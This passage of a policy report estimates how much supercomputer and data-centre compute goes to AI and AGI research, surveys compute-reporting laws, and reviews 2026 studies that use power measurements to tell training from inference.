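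The reverse also happens. A project led by William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the three outside the count, studies extreme weather. It would look like ordinary climate research from its subject, but it uses machine learning to generate huge numbers of possible weather patterns. Climate researchers were already using machine learning on supercomputers by 2018. *Deploying Scientific AI Networks at Petaflop Scale*, a 2020 paper, describes a neural network that finds extreme weather in climate data. The work shared the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, and reached a peak of 1.13 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

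Official labels don't reliably show what a supercomputer is used for. Argonne sorted Aurora's first projects into "pillars" such as simulation and learning. *Aurora*, a 2025 paper on the machine, lists a materials project under learning, but the program it names for that project, BerkeleyGW, uses the laws of physics to calculate how electrons behave.

The share of Frontier and Aurora's INCITE time spent on AI calculations is probably between the figures in the first two rows of the table. The nine projects in the first row do mostly AI, and the 15 others in the second row do some. To narrow the range, we would need to know how each of those 15 divides its hours, and the summaries don't include that.

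### Earlier and broader counts

Wayne Joubert and colleagues at Oak Ridge published a more detailed study in 2022, when the laboratory's leading machine was Summit. They looked at whether each project used machine learning and for what purpose, such as replacing part of a simulation or analysing its results. Summit has since been retired, so the study is now mainly useful for its method. Because it sorts projects by the role of AI, nobody has to decide whether a mixed project counts as an AI project.

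Gil and Jha report a much higher figure for the NSF, where more than half of requests for computer time involved AI methods, alone or combined with other methods. This doesn't contradict the INCITE count, because AI's share of requests can be very different from its share of hours. Suppose that 60 AI projects ask for 1,000 hours each and 40 simulation projects ask for 10,000 each. AI then accounts for 60% of the requests but only 13% of the hours. The workshop's participants thought something like this happens in practice. Supercomputing centres tend to picture AI as a few enormous training runs, while much academic AI research consists of many small student projects.

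Many academic AI researchers also avoid the national machines. AI conferences have frequent deadlines, and a researcher whose job is stuck in a queue may miss one. Applicants for computing time have to explain what they will do and what they expect to find, which is hard when the research is exploratory. Many groups therefore prefer a small cluster of their own, even if graduate students have to maintain it. If AI accounts for a low share of a national supercomputer's use, these inconveniences may be part of the reason, so the low share is weak evidence that academics have little interest in AI or need little compute for it.

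### What computer records and scientific papers add

A supercomputer's records can show how a project used its allocated hours. The scheduler, which decides when each job runs, records who submitted the job, how many nodes it used and for how long. Many centres also record which of their ready-made software packages, or modules, each user loads. If a job loads PyTorch, a popular toolkit for neural networks, it probably involves AI. Some centres release records for research, such as *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021).

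However, module records are likely to miss a lot of AI use. *Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and High Performance Computing on NSF-supported Cyberinfrastructure* (Huerta, Khan and colleagues, 2020) explains that supercomputing centres typically update their software twice a year, while AI toolkits change much more often. AI researchers therefore tend to bring their own software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. The log may show only that a container started. Module records can also overcount AI use, because scientists sometimes use PyTorch for ordinary mathematics.

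Measurements of the chips avoid some of these problems. Heavy use of 16-bit arithmetic suggests AI, since traditional simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers. But this test is becoming less reliable. In one INCITE project, Aiichiro Nakano's team at the University of Southern California uses low-precision arithmetic to speed up a physics simulation of light and matter, alongside a separate neural network. A chip's counters might not distinguish the simulation from the neural network.

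Scientific papers are better at explaining why someone did a calculation. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) sorts papers by whether they used supercomputers with or without AI. In one example, researchers used high-performance computing to process maps and other geographical data, and AI to predict where landslides were likely. But papers usually appear long after the calculation and rarely say how many hours each part took. Researchers also publish few of their failures, so a machine used for failed experiments half the time could look much more productive than it was.

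The best available method is to combine these sources. The award list shows a project's purpose, the scheduler records show its hours, and the software and chip records show the type of calculation. Outsiders can usually use only the award list, because laboratories keep most detailed logs private.

### AI for science and research aimed at AGI

Most of the AI on these machines has a narrow scientific purpose. One of the nine projects in the first row of the table is training a model to interpret images of plants, and another is designing proteins from written descriptions. Even the large language models are specialised. Silvia Crivelli's team at Lawrence Berkeley is building a 100-billion-parameter model from the medical records of American veterans, partly to identify patients at risk of suicide. A team at Oak Ridge is training an existing 400-billion-parameter model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick,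 to reason about networks of genes and proteins.

AuroraGPT comes closest to the work of the leading AI companies. The project, led by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, aims to build general-purpose models for science with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. It trains them on general text, computer code and scientific data. It has the largest award on the 2026 list, with 3 million node-hours on Aurora and 75,000 on Polaris. Argonne lists 770,000 Aurora hours for it in 2025, so its allocation on that machine has grown nearly fourfold.

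If the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed, the 2026 award would provide about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. But the project has to divide its hours among several models and many tests. Judging by peak speed, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about nine hours.

Some projects study AI methods without aiming at a particular science. In 2024 INCITE gave Abhinav Bhatele 600,000 node-hours on Frontier to train new neural network architectures, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. Research like this could help AGI developers whether or not the researcher intends it to. So could some scientific projects, such as those that find better ways to train on thousands of chips. More than AuroraGPT's 4% of the hours may therefore matter for AGI, though most of the rest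 clearly has other aims.

The exact percentage doesn't matter much, because all 75 allocations together are equivalent to running about 24,000 H100s for a year, less than 1.5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Even if every one of these scientists had switched to AGI research, they would have added little to the total compute available for it.

### The shrinking public share

The public supercomputer Summit was among the leading AI machines of its time, but companies now own most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI found that their share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so the public share fell from about 60% to 20%. Public researchers still got much more compute, because public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, or about 34-fold over six years. Private capacity grew faster, at 2.7-fold a year.

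The true public share in 2025 was probably lower than 20%. The figures come from Epoch AI's incomplete list of known machines, which probably misses more private machines than public ones, since governments and universities usually announce theirs. The list may also have missed more private machines in 2025 than in 2019, in which case the real decline was steeper.

Official descriptions are sometimes out of date. In November 2025 INCITE called Aurora "the world's fastest AI machine", which may have been true among computers entered in public speed tests. Aurora's peak speed is equivalent to that of about 53,000 H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what xAI's Colossus had eight months earlier.

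### What governments had changed by late 2026

The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and supercomputers. The Department of Energy leads it. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the department had chosen the first 278 projects and formed a consortium of more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. A White House official said the government was committing more than $5 billion.

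The Genesis Mission's language has become more ambitious than its projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 awards worth $159 million, which brought the year's total to 297 projects. The awards are for work such as simulating a fusion device, finding new enzymes, extracting rare-earth metals and running particle accelerators, much like the AI projects on the INCITE list. "Super Intelligence" usually means AI that is far more capable than people, but nothing in the award descriptions suggests an attempt to build AGI. Searching government records for the word "superintelligence" would therefore give a very misleading picture.

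The department also announced these awards in dollars instead of node-hours, so outsiders can't tell how much compute each project will use. It's easier to estimate the compute from Microsoft's contribution to the mission, $40 million of cloud computing and AI credits over three years. Burt reasonably calls this contribution a drop in the bucket. If researchers spent all of it on H100s at $2 an hour, they could keep about 760 running for the whole period.

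New machines could change the balance more than the grants do. In October 2025 the department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a computer at Argonne. It would have 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100e, or nearly five times Aurora's capacity. A $1 billion partnership with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge lets the government and the companies share the computing power. This sharing will make public machines harder to study, because a computer at a national laboratory may spend part of its time on a company's private work.

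Europe has concentrated on giving businesses and researchers easier access to supercomputers. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that offer expert help and time on EuroHPC machines. The largest of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

Britain opened its main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, in July 2025. *Isambard-AI* (2024) presents it as a supercomputer designed specifically for AI, unlike Frontier or Aurora, which also had to be good at traditional simulation. The machine has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The government aims to expand the national AI Research Resource at least 20-fold by 2030. Twenty Isambard-AIs would have the equivalent of about 109,000 H100s, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.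 These programmes can make a big difference to academics, but they are much too small to reverse the shift towards companies.

### Weapons and intelligence machines

Award lists leave out the computers that governments use for secret work. The best-known example is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its speed and general purpose are public. It simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. But the individual calculations are classified, so outsiders can't count El Capitan's AI projects as they can count Frontier's.

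The weapons laboratories use some AI. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three laboratories to share. One of the Genesis Mission's stated challenges is to speed up the design of weapons systems, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) includes national security among the mission's aims. But using a finished model for weapons research is inference, and it isn't evidence that the laboratories are trying to train a more general one.

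Budgets put a rough limit on what these laboratories could be doing. The agency responsible for American nuclear weapons spends about $800 million a year on its main computing programme, including staff and software. OpenAI spent about 20 times as much on cloud computing in 2025. The programme could afford useful AI experiments, but it couldn't secretly match the leading companies without much more money from elsewhere.

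Procurement records can also show what kind of work a buyer plans to do. Weapons simulations traditionally need fast 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's B300 is very slow at it, so an agency that bought thousands of B300s would probably want them mainly for AI. El Capitan's AMD chips are good at both 64-bit arithmetic and the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI, so buying them reveals much less about the intended use.

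Intelligence agencies publish almost nothing about their computers, but large buildings and power lines are hard to hide. Press reports put the power supply of the US National Security Agency's data centre in Utah at 65 megawatts. If all of that went to Nvidia's GB200 chips and their servers, the site could hold about 78,000 H100e, less than 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The real number is probably far lower, because the site also needs cooling and stores a lot of data. But the agency may have other sites, and it can rent computers. In 2022 the US Defense Department signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a combined limit of $9 billion, that cover work up to top secret. We can't tell from that limit how much the department has spent or what for.

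An intelligence agency's silence is weak evidence that it is training an AGI, because it would also keep quiet about breaking codes or translating intercepted phone calls. A secret AGI project could still exist. A machine with 100,000 H100e would be only 0.5% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, far less than the uncertainty in estimates of the total, so those estimates couldn't reveal it. A project on the scale of the leading companies would be much harder to conceal, since it would need more than a million H100e, about a gigawatt of power and many specialists whom those companies also want to hire.

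### China's missing supercomputers

China's leading supercomputers used to rank near the top of the Top500, and one held first place as recently as 2017. By 2021 China had reportedly built two machines capable of more than 10^18 operations a second, a successor to Sunway TaihuLight and another in the Tianhe series, but their operators did not submit either to the ranking. The United States had restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputing centres that April. Many observers think the operators wanted to avoid drawing attention to their machines and suppliers.

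Scientific papers have filled in some of the gaps. A Chinese team that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a quantum circuit on the new Sunway machine described a run on nearly 42 million processor cores. The following year, another team reported using more than 37 million cores to train language models with trillions of parameters. Feng and colleagues' paper on their brain simulation also included many details about LineShine's memory and speed.

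The language model paper shows that China had tried very large-scale AI training on a national supercomputer before ChatGPT existed, but not that the machine spent much time on AI. A team can test in a few hours whether an enormous model runs at a good speed, while training it properly would take months. Chinese scientists also choose which results to publish, and may need permission to describe a sensitive machine. Papers can therefore establish that a machine exists and has done a certain kind of work, but counting them won't show how a machine's time is divided.

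A machine's absence from the ranking is even weaker evidence of its purpose. Operators might leave it out to protect suppliers from sanctions, to conceal military work or, as Western companies probably do, to save computing time. China's unlisted supercomputers may also matter less to its progress towards AGI than the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. These companies have more reason to train general-purpose models and have bought many chips designed for that.

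## Checking what operators say about their compute

Company disclosures and lists of supercomputer awards show outsiders only what operators choose to reveal. Governments can check these accounts by requiring operators to report, with penalties for false statements, and by measuring what the machines are doing. Both methods are at an early stage. The reporting laws mainly cover individual AI models, and researchers have tested the measurements only on a few chips or in simulations.

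### Reporting laws and their thresholds

The first American reporting rule lasted 15 months. Under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, companies had to tell the federal government about training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP, and about their cybersecurity and risk management (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

The order also required anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report its location and computing power. These reports would have made it much easier to count the largest clusters, but not to find out what they were used for. The Commerce Department proposed collecting both kinds of report every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

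The main rules as of December 2026 are as follows:

| Rule | Threshold for one model | Main reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission; technical documents on request | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Public safety plan and model reports; confidential risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services | In effect since January 2026 |
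| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same, with the confidential part going to a financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Closely follows California and New York | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed in July 2026 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the designation to models trained with less compute. The developer's technical documents must state how much compute and energy the training used. This makes the EU's rule the closest to requiring a real account of compute, though the account covers only one model and leaves out the rest of the developer's work.

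California's law requires much less information about compute. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to publish the amount of compute, so readers of a report can infer at most that it was over the threshold.

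New York's version uses the same threshold and list (bill text, New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July, with definitions and thresholds that closely match those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

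Illinois's audit requirement goes further than anything in California or New York. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, developers must hire an independent third party every year to check that they are complying with the act. These audits could make the safety reports much more trustworthy, but they probably won't reveal how developers divide their compute. Auditors check whether a company has met its legal duties, and accounting for its chips doesn't seem to be one of them.

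No federal law appears to fill this gap. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme in which companies can let the government examine models before release. A federal testing centre also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These arrangements are for finding out what a model can do, not how a company uses its chips. Congress could also weaken the state laws. A House draft from June would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

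### Why thresholds reveal so little about total use

A threshold for one model covers a tiny part of a leading developer's computing. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips available to OpenAI at the end of 2025 could reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours, less than half a percent of a year's capacity. OpenAI could release a model that had just passed the threshold and publish the same report whether it used its chips for experiments or for answering customers during the rest of the year.

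These laws mostly don't cover experiments. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and most of its other runs probably used far less than 10^26 FLOP. A company could therefore double its research compute without having to report anything new.

The thresholds also miss some capable models. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-5 above the EU threshold but below the American ones, and Kimi K2 Thinking below all of them. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking is much more capable than GPT-4, which is above the EU threshold. As software improves, a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

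*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, argues for starting with required transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write particular safety techniques into law, but a weaker reason to leave compute out of the required disclosures, since the shares used for training, experiments and inference would mean much the same thing after the technology had changed. Developers would still have to agree on how to count borderline uses, but a common definition would make their figures easier to compare than the ones they volunteer now.

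### What governments keep confidential

The public never sees much of what developers report. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, usually every three months. The state's public records law exempts both these summaries and reports of serious safety incidents. The summaries might contain useful hints about automated research, but developers are required to assess risk, not to measure how much computing the models did.

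Developers can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. New York has the same rules on redaction and limits access to the internal-use summaries to authorised staff. From 2028 its regulator will publish a yearly report, with information about incidents anonymised and combined across developers. In the EU, developers give the documents that state a model's training compute to regulators who ask for them, but don't have to publish them.

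Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because details of a security weakness could help thieves. But the secrecy also means that people trying to judge how much compute goes into AGI research can't see the most useful figures the law requires.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

Physical measurement could help where the law requires no figures. Nearly everything a chip does changes how much electricity it uses, and training has an unusually regular pattern. The chip repeats a cycle with three parts:

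1. In the forward pass, it predicts the next token throughout a batch of text.
2. In the backward pass, it works out how to adjust each parameter.
3. In the optimizer update, it makes the adjustments.

The first two parts involve a lot of arithmetic. During the update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

In a large training run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together and must exchange results before continuing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models data centre power as dropping by around 30% during these exchanges, about once a second.

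Inference is less regular than training. The chip processes a user's prompt in a short burst of arithmetic, then generates the reply one token at a time, which mostly involves reading memory. New requests arrive while others finish, and nobody knows in advance how long each reply will be. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) therefore treats inference as a load that varies with demand, and training as an industrial load that is fairly steady over hours and stays close to the chips' rated power for days or months. Other work, such as simulating galaxies, rendering video or mining cryptocurrency, has its own patterns.

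The regular cycle of training also stands out more as the number of chips grows. Suppose that 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts. If they rise and fall together, the site's power varies by

10,000 × 100 W = 1 megawatt

If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical variation is only

√10,000 × 100 W = 10 kilowatts

A meter at the edge of a site might therefore detect a large training run even though it can't distinguish one chip from another.

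### Identifying the work of a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ran the clearest test on real hardware, described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a coil around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of changes in the current. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip.

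A program then sorted the recordings in two steps, first separating AI from everything else and then training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on models they had left out when they built it, to check that it had not just memorised particular models. It was right 97% of the time, whereas labelling every recording "training" would have been right about 55% of the time. The optimizer update seemed to be the most distinctive part of training.

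The equipment doesn't need to be especially fast. The coil's output was sampled about 10 million times a second, but the program did almost as well with 1/256 as many samples. Recording length is a bigger problem, because every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. If one training step took 20 seconds, many five-second recordings would miss the update, and inspectors would have to watch for longer.

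### What the other methods need from the operator

Other studies from 2026 use the chip's own sensors, the power supply of a whole site, or recordings of the work that an operator has declared. Each needs a different kind of access:

| Measurement | What inspectors need | Largest test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current in a chip's power cable | Physical access to the chip | One H200 | 97% right at sorting training, inference and other work |
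| Chip's own sensors | Readings that the operator can't alter | Eight chips at once | 98% right at telling training from everything else |
| Power of a whole site | A fast meter that the operator doesn't control | Simulation | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes |
| Chip current compared with declared work | A complete list of permitted work, and a chance to record it | One H200 | At least 99.9% of recordings of undeclared training flagged |

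These percentages don't show which method is best, because the tests used different workloads and were designed to answer different questions. An operator trying to hide what its computers are doing can also lower the detection rates.

Built-in sensors are the cheapest option. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, without slowing the chips down. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. When they built the program using data from eight types and tested it on ordinary work on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. This suggests that inspectors wouldn't need to rebuild the program for every new type of chip.

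The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could tamper with them. A regulator would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them, and a way to confirm that the monitoring program is genuine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such protections don't exist yet. The problem is smaller for a cloud company checking on a customer, since the company runs the machines and the customer doesn't control the sensors. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so its suppliers may already be able to tell roughly how much of their hardware it uses for training.

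Metering a whole site's power requires no access to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues' program searches for a repeated rise and fall in power. It follows this pattern as it speeds up or slows down, because one overheated or faulty chip can delay all the others. In their simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary electricity meter that records usage every 15 minutes would be too slow.

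They set the program to raise a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so a site that did no training would still set off about three alarms a day. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced the chance of a false alarm to roughly one in a thousand. But the program detects any regular cycle, and large batches of inference can produce a similar one, as can some work unrelated to AI.

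Comparing a chip's activity with its operator's declaration takes the most cooperation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's supply current while it ran permitted inference or sat idle, then used a program to flag anything different. The program required no examples of forbidden work, only good recordings of permitted work. When those recordings came from a single session, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference on other days.

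Kimpson reports one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip ran inference for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. No false alarms occurred during inference, though with so little data the true rate on a busy chip could still be as high as six an hour.

### Estimating the amount of computing

Even if inspectors know what kind of work a chip is doing, they can't easily calculate how much it has done. The energy a machine uses is

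total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The meter measures only total energy, which includes overhead such as cooling and idle power. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where in memory the data are. If this could be anywhere between 1 and 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a billion joules of computing could represent anything from 5 × 10^20 to 10^21 operations.

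Kimpson and colleagues measured these uncertainties on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power record couldn't rule out undeclared computing equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. With much stricter checks, including running the declared work again under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%. Power records alone are therefore a poor way to check an operator's total, but they could be useful to inspectors who can also repeat some of the work.

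### From the laboratory to a data centre

A large site would be a much harder test than any of these studies. Even a program that stayed 97% accurate would mislabel about 3,000 chips at a time on a site with 100,000. Watching for longer would help only if the mistakes were mostly random. If the program consistently confused one unusual kind of inference with training, it would make the same mistake on additional recordings.

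Some evidence comes from larger systems. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes measurements in cloud data centres, from single chips up to whole racks or rows, that found distinct power patterns when models processed prompts and when they generated replies. Rahman and Tajdari cite the same work as showing that training and inference have systematically different patterns across Microsoft's cloud. So the power patterns of training and inference probably still differ in large systems, but it is unclear whether accuracy would stay at 97% or 98%.

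The whole-site method has the weakest evidence, because companies don't publish detailed power records and Kimpson and colleagues had to invent a realistic site. They took the training pattern from published measurements but made their own model of inference, which they had not checked against real records. The result from a single A100 adds little support, because its training cycle changed its power by only a few watts out of about 370. The change was small because one chip never has to wait for others. Batteries that smooth a site's demand to help the electricity grid could also hide the training cycle from an outside meter.

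At a cooperative site, inspectors could estimate how the operator divides its capacity by measuring a random sample of chips. If half of all the chips were being used for training and inspectors put probes on 1,000 of them at random, the measured share would usually be within about three percentage points of the truth, before allowing for mislabelled chips. That would be more accurate than most outside estimates of how a company splits its compute. None of the 2026 studies tried this kind of sampling.

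### Why the type of work doesn't reveal its purpose

Training a model to recommend advertisements can involve much the same calculations as training one meant to lead to AGI, and none of the programs in these studies is designed to determine a model's purpose.

Inference is just as ambiguous, because companies also use it for research, and a probe could label much of a reinforcement learning run as inference. This matters for the research bottleneck claim, since a company that used more and more of its chips for automated research could look as if it were only serving more customers.

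A pattern that looks exactly like training doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson included runs that did the usual training calculations but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. His program flagged all of their recordings, as it did for real training. He compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, where inspectors find something that doesn't match the operator's declaration and still have to ask why.
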